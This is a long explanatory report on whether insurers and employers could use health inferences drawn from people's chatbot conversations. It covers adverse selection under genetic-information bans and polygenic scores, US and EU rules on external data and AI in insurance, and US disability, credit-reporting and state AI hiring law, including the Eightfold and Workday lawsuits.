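Most western European countries have kept insurers from seeing private genetic test results since about 2003 or earlier, according to The Conversation's *Why insurers are wrong about Canada's genetic non-discrimination law* (2017). Hoy and Durnin found no apparent significant harm to life insurance in those countries.

*Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* (Dixon, Horton and colleagues, 2024) points out that annual reports on the British agreement also suggest it has had little effect. But the agreement allows people to keep a bad result to themselves, and the reports cannot include those who did. When a customer dies, the insurer may learn the cause of death but not what the customer knew when they bought the policy.

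*Japanese insurers' attitudes toward adverse selection and genetic discrimination* reports interviews with nine employees of insurers. Seven thought adverse selection was not a significant problem, because it was not affecting profits, even though some applicants seemed to be hiding genetic results. One employee explained that large insurers spread their risks over many customers and products. Nine interviews are too few to settle the question, but these employees had little reason to understate the problem.

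Canada's ban would be the best test, since it has no financial limit and the actuaries predicted such large increases, but no insurer seems to have published claims data that isolate its effect. Nine years may also be too short to see an effect. In Lombardo's model, total claims rise by less than 1% in the first ten years and by as much as 5% after 30, as older policies end and people with hidden risks begin to die. Britain's longer record is therefore more reassuring than the absence of visible damage in Canada, which is evidence against an immediate crisis but not against a gradual increase.

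### Genetic risks that almost everyone has

Polygenic scores could let many more people learn their genetic risks. These scores combine the small effects of many gene variants to estimate someone's risk of diseases such as diabetes or heart disease. Very few people test positive for a rare disorder, but anyone can get a polygenic score. Yanes, Tiller and colleagues (2024) note in *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* that the two reports for Canada's Privacy Commissioner did not model the scores' effect.

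A score for one disease may be a weak predictor of whether an individual will develop it. Dixon and colleagues give the example of ovarian cancer, which 1.6% of women develop in their lifetime. Among the 5% of women with the highest scores, 2.1% do. Few people would buy a larger policy because of that difference.

Combining the scores reveals more than using each one separately. *Genetic health risks, insurance, and retirement* (2020) used scores for 27 diseases and causes of early death in 9,272 older Americans. A related study, *Genetic risk scores in life insurance underwriting*, found that the scores could identify people whose median lifespan was 2.6 years shorter, after adjusting for information an insurer might already have. Yanes and colleagues report that these people were the tenth with the highest combined scores.

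That difference is large enough to interest an insurer, but the study cannot show adverse selection. The researchers did not tell participants their scores, so nobody could act on them. The participants were also older than most people who buy life insurance.

Yanes and colleagues expect the effect on the market to be small, partly because almost everyone will have a high score for some diseases and a low score for others, which makes it harder for people to know whether they are a bad risk overall. However, a company could still combine the scores into a single estimate of lifespan and sell that to customers. Macdonald is also fairly unconcerned, since combined genetic risks usually fall within the range of medical risks that underwriters already handle. Rensink and colleagues say it is uncertain whether personalised predictions will cause real adverse selection.

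### When the insurer knows something the applicant does not

With chat logs, unlike genetic tests, the insurer might know more than the applicant. A model could rate the 40-year-old applicant as "probably depressed", and an insurer could receive that rating without the applicant seeing it. People cannot buy extra cover because of an inference they do not know about, so a ban on using it would leave the existing pool mostly unchanged, and the figures for normal amounts of cover would apply.

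Under a ban, low-risk customers would still miss out on lower premiums. Suppose the premium for ordinary risk is 1 and 10% of customers have twice that risk, so a single price for everyone would be 1.10. If chats identified the high-risk customers perfectly, their premium would rise to 2 and everyone else's would fall to 1, a saving of 9%. A ban would prevent both changes. Chats would sort people far less accurately, so the saving would be smaller and insurers would charge some low-risk people more by mistake.

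However, although the applicant might not know the rating, they do know that they have felt low for several weeks, and that could lead them to buy disability insurance. Adverse selection depends on what the applicant believes about their own health, even if they know little about the model.

A ban could even prevent one kind of adverse selection. Macdonald recounts that in the early 1980s most British life insurers charged smokers and non-smokers the same. One company then offered non-smokers a lower price, which gave them a reason to leave its competitors, and almost all of these introduced separate prices within a few years. If one insurer began using chats, others could similarly end up with the customers it had priced out. They would then have a reason to buy chats too, even if they disliked the practice, unless a ban stopped every insurer from using them.

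An insurer that knows more than its customers may also keep some of the benefit. If it infers that an applicant is unusually healthy, and neither the applicant nor rival insurers know this, it can charge the standard price and keep the extra profit. *Inverse Selection*, by Markus Brunnermeier, Rohit Lamba and Carlos Segura-Rodriguez, studies this situation and finds that forcing the insurer to reveal what it has learned can improve overall welfare.

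If people could see that a model had rated them likely to become ill, but insurers were banned from using the rating, some would buy more cover because of it. Applicants would then have the information advantage instead of insurers, and the price would move towards the figures for people who buy double the cover.

### When the applicant already knows

A person who has described symptoms to a chatbot knows about them, so an insurer can ask about them on the application form instead of using the chat log. If the applicant answers truthfully, a ban on using chat logs makes no difference to the premium.

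Such a ban could raise premiums if applicants lie. In the Japanese survey, 60% of insurance employees ranked applicants who conceal their current physical condition as their main concern. Suppose 10% of applicants have had depression and cost twice as much to insure as the others, and a fifth of them hide it. The insurer charges those who disclose it more and pools the rest with its ordinary customers. The break-even premium for that pool is about 2% higher than if nobody lied, or about 4% higher if those who hide their depression buy twice the normal amount of coverage.

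In this example, a ban on using chat logs would raise ordinary customers' premiums by at most those amounts, and only if the chats would have exposed every lie. Insurers would catch some of the lies anyway through medical and prescription records, and some of the liars would not have discussed their depression with a chatbot. Others would stop doing so if they thought insurers were reading their chats.

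If the law also stopped the insurer from asking about depression, all of the 10% with depression would pay the ordinary price. The premium would then be 1.10, or 1.18 if they bought twice as much cover as everyone else. Banning one source of the information would therefore raise premiums much less than banning any use of it.

### When a chatbot teaches people their risks

Chatbots may widen the gap between what applicants and insurers know. The 40-year-old might learn from a chatbot that having a parent with Huntington's disease gives them an almost 50% risk of developing it. They could then ask whether to buy insurance before taking a predictive test, and how much to buy. A genetic counsellor might discuss the same questions, but most people never see one, while a chatbot can answer at any hour for free.

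Chatbots could make the pessimistic models more realistic. Lombardo assumed that 75% of people with a worrying result would look for life insurance. That seems high if people have to think of it themselves, but less so if a chatbot suggests it whenever someone uploads a genetic report. A chatbot could also explain which results an insurer may not ask about. No study seems to have measured whether people buy more insurance after discussing their health with a chatbot.

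But a chatbot may also alarm people who have no unusual risk. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people may buy too much insurance because they take harmless gene variants too seriously. If a chatbot has the same effect by linking an ordinary headache to a brain tumour, some low-risk people will buy insurance they would otherwise have skipped. They will pay more in premiums than they claim, which will slightly lower the price for everyone else.

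People learn from their chatbot conversations whether or not an insurer can read them, so a ban on using chat logs would not cause any of this. It would only stop insurers from using the logs to learn the same things.

### Banning one rare gene or many common traits

Experience with genetic bans is a poor guide to how much premiums would rise under a law that covers every health trait a model might infer. Genetic bans have had little effect on premiums, largely because the severe disorders are rare and few people take tests. Depression, poor sleep and heavy drinking are common, and people usually know about them without a test. In the example above, hiding a trait that doubles the risk of 10% of customers adds 10% to the premium before anyone changes what they buy.

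The costs of several traits overlap, because the same person may be depressed, sleep badly and drink too much. But a law that stopped insurers from considering any of these traits, whatever the source, would remove much of what they now ask about. Low-risk customers would then have a stronger reason to leave, making a spiral of rising premiums and departing customers more plausible than it has been under bans on using genetic information, where none has appeared.

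Insurers might also change what they sell. Many US disability policies already stop paying after 24 months if a claim is for mental illness. An insurer that could neither ask about depression nor infer it might shorten that period or exclude mental illness for everyone. Healthy people would then pay a reasonable price for less cover than they want, which is close to what Rothschild and Stiglitz predicted. The change would also hurt the applicant with a few weeks of low mood, who could buy the policy at the ordinary price but might not be covered for the illness they were worried about.

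## Do insurance regulators' rules on outside data and AI reach chat inferences?

US insurance regulators' newer rules on outside data and AI would probably cover a score based on someone's chats, but none forbids using one. They mostly require insurers to keep records, check for racial bias, or show that the score predicts claims. None bans pricing by health, so a life insurer that could prove its score was accurate would pass the main legal test in most states. The European Union's AI Act will add duties for life and health insurers in December 2027, but it does not ban pricing by health either.

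### Accurate prices are usually lawful

States regulate most insurance in the United States. Their laws forbid "unfair discrimination", which traditionally means treating people differently when they present the same risk. An insurer may charge smokers more than non-smokers because their expected claims differ. A price difference is unlawful if the insurer has no evidence that the risks differ, or if the price is based on a trait that state law bars insurers from using, such as race.

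New York has both kinds of rule, as the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurance, explained in *Insurance Circular Letter No. 1 (2019)*. Insurers there may not underwrite by race, creed, national origin or status as a victim of domestic violence, however well these predict claims. They may refuse coverage or charge more because of a physical or mental disability or disease, such as depression, if the law permits it and they can support the decision with "sound actuarial principles" or with actual or reasonably anticipated claims.

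The default rule does little for people whom a model mislabels, because the evidence can be about a group as a whole. In the earlier example of a depression screening tool, most flagged applicants did not have depression, but an insurer could defend charging all of them 28% more because the group's average expected claims were 28% higher.

### The insurance exception in disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main federal law against disability discrimination, has an exception for insurers known as a safe harbour. Insurers may underwrite and classify risks in ways consistent with state law, provided they do not use the exception as a "subterfuge" to evade the Act's purposes. State law generally allows accurate pricing by health, so the ADA adds little protection when an insurer has good data.

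Courts disagree about how much protection the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) adds when an insurer's data is poor. In 1999, a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld limits on AIDS coverage in health policies, even though the insurer, Mutual of Omaha, conceded that it could not justify them actuarially. The court held that the ADA requires insurers to sell disabled people the same policies as everyone else but does not regulate what those policies cover. On that reading, an applicant with depression could challenge a refusal to sell a disability policy more easily than a clause excluding mental illness.

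The same year, a federal appeals court in New York read the Act more broadly and let a couple sue Allstate, which they said had refused them life insurance because of their mental illnesses. Courts have also disagreed about whether a subterfuge requires intent to evade the Act or only a lack of actuarial support.

### Colorado's law on external consumer data

The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) covers information that insurers obtain from outside the application and medical records. It defines external consumer data as a source that an insurer uses to "supplement traditional underwriting" or to establish "lifestyle indicators", with examples including credit scores, social media habits and purchasing habits. For life insurers, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) adds risk scores that the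 insurer or another company derives from these or "similar data".

Neither definition mentions chatbots, but chat logs from a data broker would almost certainly qualify, because the insurer would be using them to supplement its underwriting. A score based on those logs would probably qualify too, even if the insurer never saw the conversations. The 2021 law also covers marketing and claims, so it could apply to an insurer that used an audience segment based on people's chats to decide who saw its adverts.

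Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination departs from the historical meaning, as ThinkAdvisor's *What Colorado's New Data Regulations Could Mean for Insurers, Agents* (2023) points out. An insurer can violate it without intending to, if three things are true:

- The data correlates with a listed trait, such as race, sex, religion or disability.
- Using the data has a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait.
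- That outcome exceeds the data's "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses.

Under the third condition, insurers keep much of the old actuarial defence. In the screening example, a 28% surcharge on flagged applicants would match their expected claims and probably be lawful, but the insurer would have trouble defending a doubled price.

Colorado's list of protected traits includes disability but not health status. Serious depression can count as a disability, but a few weeks of low mood probably would not. The life insurance regulation requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only "with respect to race", so a life insurer could do all the required checks without finding out whether its score penalised disabled people. The general ban in the statute would still apply.

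The statute also lets life and disability insurers keep using an individual's medical, family history or behavioural information if it has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to death or illness. An insurer could argue that a chat about a parent's Huntington's disease is family history. That argument would be weaker for a score from a model that combined the diagnosis with the applicant's other conversations, because the permission doesn't cover information tested as part of a model that also uses external data.

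Most of the regulation concerns how an insurer manages its data. The insurer must keep an inventory of every external source and model, with its purpose and outputs, and ensure the data is "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for its purpose. It must monitor whether its models become less accurate, and it remains responsible when a vendor supplies the score. If it decides against an applicant because of external data, it must have a process for giving them enough information to take "meaningful action". The regulation covers individual life insurance, car insurance and health plans, but not individual disability insurance, for which low mood could matter a great deal.

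### New York's two letters

New York's regulator wrote to life insurers in 2019 after investigating their use of external data. It defined this as information "not directly related to the medical condition of the applicant". An insurer could have argued that the definition excluded the 40-year-old's messages about low mood, though it would have included their question about how life insurance works.

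The Department's second letter, from July 2024, applies to every insurer authorised in New York, according to Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7* (2024). Debevoise & Plimpton's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) quotes the new definition, which no longer contains that phrase. The definition excludes prescription data, driving records and a few other conventional sources, but not chats.

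In 2019, the New York State Department of Financial Services also expressed doubts about models that "purport to make predictions about a consumer's health status" from social media, internet or mobile activity. It told insurers that they needed a valid explanation as well as statistical support for such models, but it did not ban them. A chat-based score would closely resemble these models.

That second requirement could be difficult to meet. Suppose an insurer found that people who ask chatbots about life insurance tend to die younger. If the insurer explained that asking is a proxy for illness, New York would still allow it, provided illness itself was a lawful basis for the price and the insurer had the evidence.

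According to Mayer Brown (2024), the 2024 letter requires insurers to check whether external data serves as a proxy for a protected class and, if it does, whether a "legitimate business necessity" requires its use. Phillips Lytle (2024), another law firm, describes a three-step assessment. An insurer first looks for a disproportionate adverse effect on similar applicants or a protected class. If it finds one, it must identify a legitimate explanation and then look for a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need.

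The New York rule that may help applicants most requires insurers to tell them they have a right to the specific reasons for an adverse decision, including the source of the information. In the 2019 letter, the Department counted losing access to accelerated underwriting as an adverse decision. If an insurer used a chat-based score only to send the 40-year-old to an underwriter, the applicant could still ask why, and the insurer could not refuse to answer on the ground that the vendor's model was secret.

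### The NAIC's model bulletin

In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI that state regulators can issue to the insurers they supervise. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance (NAIC, 2026). The other 22 states are not on the NAIC's list, but their general insurance laws still apply to decisions that use AI.

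Under the NAIC model bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written AI programme that covers governance, consumer notice, risk controls and vendor management (Quarles & Brady, *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin*, 2025). The bulletin applies to AI systems and predictive models in general, so it would cover a chat-based score wherever the data came from. It calls for testing for bias and unfair discrimination but does not list protected traits. Whether health is protected depends on each state's existing law, which usually allows insurers to consider it.

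The NAIC is also working on rules for companies that sell data and models to insurers. A December draft (NAIC, 2025) covered vendors for any insurance function that directly affects consumers. The next draft, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (NAIC, 2026), starts with property and casualty insurance, such as car and home cover, and encourages vendors to register voluntarily. A broker that sold chat-based scores to life insurers would be outside this first phase.

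Regulators may take some time to get to life insurance. The NAIC's working group on accelerated underwriting took five years to complete its guidance for regulators, as Hilton (2024) reported in *NAIC working group adopts long-awaited accelerated underwriting guidance*.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. It does not mention disability insurance, but other EU insurance rules treat cover for lost income as a form of health insurance, so the high-risk category may include disability insurance.

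High-risk duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Systems already on the market by December 2, 2027 will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

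A company that develops such a system will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. An insurer must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and must tell applicants that the system is in use. If the system contributes to a decision that significantly harms an applicant, they can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

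The Act requires developers to look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It has no fixed list of traits to test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights names disability and genetic features, but not health in general.

| Rule | Does it cover a chat-based score? | What must insurers or developers test for? | Is health status protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
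| Colorado's life insurance regulation | Very probably | Racial disparity | No, though the statute lists disability |
| New York's letters | Very probably | Discrimination against any legally protected class | Partly, since insurers need actuarial support to use illness or disability |
| NAIC model bulletin | Yes | Unfair discrimination under state law | Depends on the state |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, in life and health insurance | Bias that threatens fundamental rights or breaks EU discrimination law | Not in general, though the Charter names disability and genetic features |

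### What insurers object to

One objection is the cost of compliance. When Colorado extended its regulation to car and health insurers in 2025, the law firm Faegre Drinker predicted "a significant compliance lift" in *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations* (2025). Colorado has limited the burden somewhat by capping the annual compliance report at ten pages and letting insurers handle complaints through their existing procedures.

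Vendors have also objected to the NAIC's July 2026 draft, which drew 11 comment letters, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). Some commenters complained that vendors would have to certify compliance they could not control, since the insurer decides how to use the data. Others doubted that registration was really voluntary, because a regulator could stop insurers from using a vendor's product if the vendor withheld information.

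Testing for racial bias is difficult because insurers generally do not know their customers' race, and Colorado's law does not require them to ask. In a 2023 draft of its testing rule, the Colorado regulator proposed that life insurers estimate race from names and addresses. These estimates are often wrong about individuals but can reveal differences between large groups. New York lets insurers infer whether customers belong to a protected class, but only for testing, according to Locke Lord. In the European Union, the 2026 amendments give companies more freedom to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

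Insurers also worry that they will have to give up accurate data because it correlates with race. Regulators have partly accepted this concern. Colorado allows a disparity that reasonably reflects losses, and New York allows one justified by business necessity. The concern is weaker for chats because insurers do not appear to use them yet.

### How regulators have enforced the rules

Holland & Knight (2025) found no significant enforcement of the NAIC bulletin by May 2025, and neither Colorado nor New York seems to have publicly penalised a life insurer for inferring someone's health from online activity. Colorado had not finished its testing rule for life insurance when the actuarial firm Milliman reviewed the law, and it seems not to have done so since. Without a final rule, life insurers have no settled method for the racial disparity testing they are required to do.

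Regulators are still learning how insurers use AI. In March 2026, 12 states began piloting a standard set of questions about insurers' AI, aiming to adopt it at the NAIC's fall meeting. The NAIC has since widened the pilot, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

Applicants may learn little from these rules. The documents that insurers give Colorado's regulator under the 2021 law are confidential, and private litigants cannot obtain them from the regulator or use them as evidence. The regulator could therefore know that an insurer was scoring chats without rejected applicants knowing it.

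### What an insurer would have to do before scoring the applicant's chats

A life insurer would first need evidence that the score predicted deaths. It could combine a model's accuracy at detecting depression with medical research on how long people with depression live, rather than wait years to compare chats with its own claims. State laws that accept "reasonably anticipated" experience may allow that approach, but the insurer would have to account for the people the model flagged by mistake.

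In Colorado, the insurer would also have to add the chats and the model to its inventory, record how it chose the vendor, and test for racial disparity once the regulator settled on a method. If it had never used external data before, it would have to send the regulator a report first. In New York, it would have to have a valid explanation for the score, check for proxies, and be ready to tell the applicant that the information came from a chatbot. In states that have adopted the NAIC bulletin, it would have to include the score in its written AI programme. None of these US rules requires the insurer to get the regulator's permission.

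The insurer could justify using some of the applicant's three conversations more easily than others. It could easily show that a parent's Huntington's disease raises the risk of an early death, and most states let it ask about that anyway. It would struggle much more to explain why asking how life insurance works should raise the applicant's price. It could ask about the weeks of low mood on the application form, which would avoid the rules on external data altogether.

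## How could employers use such inferences, and what law stops them?

Many employers use software to score job applicants, but no employer is known to have rejected anyone because of a chatbot conversation. In the United States, an employer that rejected the 40-year-old because a model had labelled them "probably depressed" would likely break federal disability law, even if the label was wrong. The law protects people much less against a prediction that they will become ill later. Applicants seldom learn why an employer rejected them.

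### Where an inference could enter

| Point of entry | What employers are known to do | What nobody has documented |
|---|---|---|
| Screening software | Score and rank applicants | Adding chats bought from a data broker |
| Purchased profiles | Buy background checks and, in the past, profiles built from online data | Buying a health score based on chats |
| Interview chatbots | Question candidates and assess their answers | Rejecting someone over an illness inferred from the answers |
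| Work accounts | Search chat logs and analyse the mood of staff messages | Using an inferred illness against a named employee |
| Wellness programmes | Offer apps that predict health needs | Giving a manager one employee's predicted condition |

Employers have bought online profiles before. In 2012, the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allegations that it had marketed such profiles to recruiters without following the rules for background checks.

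Employers can collect conversations without a broker by using a chatbot to interview candidates. In a LinkedIn survey described in JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*, 66% of recruiters planned to increase their use of AI for pre-screening interviews in 2026. Candidates are probably more guarded with an employer's chatbot than with ChatGPT, but someone explaining a gap in their CV may still disclose an illness.

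Some employers also use models to analyze what their staff write. CNBC reported in 2024 that Delta Air Lines used software from a company called Aware to track trends and sentiment in employees' messages. Aware said this analysis did not identify individuals. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that Castlight, a wellness company that ran health apps for employers, used insurance claims and searches in its app to infer which women might be planning a pregnancy. Castlight sent the women advice and told employers only how many there were.

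### What an employer may ask, and when

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to employers with at least 15 workers. Before offering someone a job, an employer may not give them a medical examination or ask whether they have a disability, though it may ask whether they can do particular tasks. After making an offer, it may ask about health, including depression, if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. If it then withdraws the offer because of a disability, its reason must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. Once someone starts work, medical questions must also meet that test, except in voluntary wellness programmes.

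This order helps people detect discrimination. A candidate who loses an offer just after filling in a medical questionnaire has a fair idea why.

Employers must keep the results of permitted medical questions and examinations confidential, but this rule may not cover what employees volunteer. Gary Messier told his employer, Thrivent Financial, about his migraines when it emailed to ask why he was absent, and the company was later accused of telling prospective employers about them. In 2012, a federal appeals court in Chicago held that the confidentiality rule did not apply because the email was not a medical inquiry. An employee who tells a human resources chatbot about their depression without being asked could also lack this protection.

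### Is running a model over chats a medical inquiry?

The EEOC, which enforces the ADA in employment, defines a medical examination as a procedure or test that seeks information about someone's impairments or health. A written test can qualify. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a company required employees seeking promotion to answer 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. It said it used the answers to measure traits relevant to management, and no psychologist interpreted them. A federal appeals court still held that the test was a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness.

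A model built to detect depression has the same purpose, so using it on applicants' chats before an offer would probably be unlawful. Under EEOC guidance from 1995, an employer may not ask a third party a disability-related question that it could not ask the applicant. Buying the answer from a broker looks like a way of asking a third party, though an employer might object that the ADA restricts inquiries "of a job applicant" and that it had asked the applicant nothing.

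A model that rates "optimism" is harder to classify. In 2022 guidance on AI, the EEOC said that asking whether friends describe an applicant as generally optimistic was not a disability-related inquiry, but that an employer might still violate the ADA if a test with such questions screened out someone because of major depression. The EEOC removed this guidance from its website in January 2025, though the ADA itself has not changed. No court seems to have decided whether using a model to read someone's chats counts as a medical examination.

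Several federal appeals courts have let people sue over unlawful medical inquiries without showing that they have a disability. That could help applicants whom a model wrongly labels as ill.

### When the model is wrong

The ADA also protects people whom an employer "regards as" having an impairment. Since Congress amended the Act in 2008, they have only had to show that the employer acted against them because of an actual or perceived impairment, not that the employer thought the impairment would limit them. If a manager rejected the 40-year-old after reading "probable depression" in a report, it would not matter that the applicant had never been depressed.

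The employer could argue that the impairment was both minor and "transitory", meaning expected to last six months or less. Courts judge this objectively, so the manager's claim to have expected the depression to pass would not be enough.

Applicants have a weaker case if the software shows only an overall score. Suppose it gives the 40-year-old 2 out of 5, partly because of the messages about low mood, but the report does not mention health, so the manager has not perceived an impairment. The ADA also forbids selection criteria that screen out people with disabilities, unless the criteria are job-related and necessary, and unlike GINA it does not always require proof of intent. But the rule on selection criteria protects only people who have a disability. An applicant whom the model wrongly classified as depressed might have no claim under either rule, unless a court treated the software's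 inference as the employer's own perception.

### Why a predicted illness is the hard case

Ronald Shell applied to operate heavy equipment for the railway company BNSF. BNSF turned him down because his body mass index was above 40, which it associated with a risk of developing sleep apnoea, diabetes and heart disease. In 2019, a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for BNSF. The court reasoned that the ADA protects someone whom an employer regards as "having" an impairment, and that BNSF feared only that Shell would develop one.

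A federal appeals court in Atlanta reached a similar conclusion that year. A massage business had fired Kimberly Lowe because its owner feared she would catch Ebola on a trip to Ghana. The court held that the ADA did not cover a healthy employee whose employer thought she might become ill because of something she chose to do.

Under these rulings, an applicant's protection would depend heavily on how a model's output is worded. "Probably depressed" describes a present impairment, while "likely to become depressed within two years" describes a future one. A vendor could reduce the applicant's protection by changing the label, even if the prediction and the messages behind it stayed the same. A court might look past the label if the prediction depended on present symptoms.

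The courts' reading is defensible, because almost everyone is at risk of some illness and Congress passed a separate law for genetic risk. But rejecting healthy people because of a forecast of illness does much the same harm as rejecting people who are already ill, and the forecast may be less accurate than a diagnosis.

The ADA also bars an employer from rejecting an applicant because of the known disability of someone they have a relationship with, which may help when the prediction depends on a relative's illness. In *Larimer v. IBM* (2004), the appeals court in Chicago gave the example of an employer that fears an employee will develop a blood relative's genetic disease. The 40-year-old might therefore have an ADA claim over the parent's Huntington's as well as a GINA claim. The ADA rule also covers a spouse's illness, which GINA may not.

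California goes further than federal law by protecting people regarded as having a condition that has no present disabling effect but may become a disability. That would help someone a model labelled as having an early or mild disorder, but perhaps not someone with only a statistical risk of one.

### When a score is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), passed in 1970, regulates reports used to judge people's eligibility for credit, insurance or jobs. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), filed against the hiring software company Eightfold, includes the Act's definitions. A consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, normally for a fee, to supply consumer reports to others. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency about matters including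 someone's character, "personal characteristics, or mode of living". The information must be used, expected to be used or collected at least partly to judge eligibility.

A depression score based on chats concerns personal characteristics, so a company that regularly sold such scores for insurance or employment decisions would probably be a consumer reporting agency. The FTC took a similar position in 2007, when it alleged that two companies selling prescription histories to insurers were supplying consumer reports.

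The FCRA's requirements differ between jobs and insurance.

| Stage | Job applicant | Insurance applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the employer or insurer gets the report | Separate written disclosure and written permission | No permission needed for an ordinary underwriting report |
| If the report contains medical information | Specific written consent, and the information must be relevant | Affirmative consent |
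| Before a decision against the applicant | Copy of the report and a summary of their rights | No advance notice |
| After the decision | Notice naming the agency, with rights to a free copy and to dispute errors | The same |

Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains that the employer must put the disclosure in a document of its own, although the law lets the employer include the request for permission there. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

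The FCRA defines medical information as information derived from a healthcare provider or the consumer that relates to past, present or future health. Messages about low mood seem to qualify, since the consumer wrote them, and a model's label derived from those messages arguably does too. Because the definition includes future health, the FCRA might require consent for a forecast of depression even where the ADA would let an employer act on it.

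In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an insurer must notify an applicant that a report affected their price only if the applicant would have paid less had the insurer not considered the report. In the earlier pricing example, the people whose price rose from $109.60 to $160 because of their chats would get a notice, but those whose price fell to $104 would not.

### Sellers that the Act may not reach

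An employer that reads its own employees' chatbot accounts does not need a reporting agency, so the FCRA would usually not apply. The Act also excludes reports that contain only information about "transactions or experiences" between the consumer and the company making the report. A chatbot company that sold its users' conversations might rely on this exclusion, but its argument would be weaker if it added data from other companies.

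Data brokers can also argue that they sell information only for marketing. In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, proposed a rule that would have weakened this defence. It would have treated information as used for eligibility if a buyer used it that way, even if the broker had not expected it. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025. Without that rule, a broker that sells an "anxiety" segment for advertising can more easily deny that it sold a consumer report if an insurer secretly uses the segment for pricing.

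### The case against Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in January 2026. They allege that it collects information such as social media profiles, location and device activity, and uses it to score applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They argue that these scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold gave applicants no chance to see or correct them. Their summary of the claims does not mention chatbot conversations.

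Kistler and Bhaumik do not have to prove that the scores are biased. According to the National Law Review, each wilful violation they prove could bring damages of $100 to $1,000, which could add up to a very large sum in a class action. Eightfold replied in July that it is a software company that does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

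The judge heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on August 4 and had not ruled when the law firm Epstein Becker Green reviewed the case in *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The CFPB had supported the plaintiffs' general theory in 2024 guidance on algorithmic hiring scores, but it rescinded that guidance in 2025. The court still has to interpret the statute. If Eightfold wins because it uses only data that candidates and employers provided, a broker that collects chats from other sources could not easily rely on the ruling.

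### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let him pursue the theory that Workday is directly liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants to join the age claim in a nationwide collective action.

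Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 seems to be the closest any court has come to addressing inferred health. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring tools can use signs such as medical leave to screen out applicants for their "inferred health status". Lin let the claim go forward, but she decided only that Hughes had permission to add these allegations, not whether Workday's tools infer anyone's health (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

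In the same ruling, Lin held that California's anti-discrimination law may apply to Workday's tools even when the applicant and the job are in another state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs them in California. A California vendor that scored chatbot conversations might face the same argument.

### State laws on AI in hiring

| State | Rule and date | What it does | Main limit |
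|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Human Rights Act amendment, since January 1, 2026 | Bans discriminatory uses of AI and requires notice | The state withdrew its draft rules on what a notice must contain |
| California | Anti-discrimination regulations, since October 1, 2025 | Apply existing law to systems that make or facilitate employment decisions | Applicants still have to prove discrimination |
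| California | Privacy regulations on automated decisions, from January 1, 2027 | Require disclosures and, with exceptions, a way to opt out | Employers can use the exceptions to refuse an opt-out |
| California | AB 1883, from January 1, 2027 | Bans AI surveillance that infers employees' emotional states | Does not cover job applicants |
| California | SB 947, from July 1, 2027 | Limits automated discipline and dismissal | Gives applicants little help |
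| Colorado | SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027 | Requires notice and disclosure for important automated decisions | Drops the risk assessments in an earlier law that never took effect |

California's governor signed AB 1883 and SB 947 on September 30, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored them. AB 1883 comes closest to addressing inferences from chats. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) covers tools that collect employees' communications, so it would probably stop an employer from using AI to find signs of low mood in workplace chatbot logs. An earlier version would have restricted inferences about disability, but legislators removed that part. An employer could therefore argue that "probable depression" is a medical condition and not an emotional state. It might also claim to be looking for suicide risk, because the law permits surveillance tools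 "to ensure safety".

The penalty is up to $500 per violation. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) warns that penalties could add up if the state counts each employee or each use as a separate violation.

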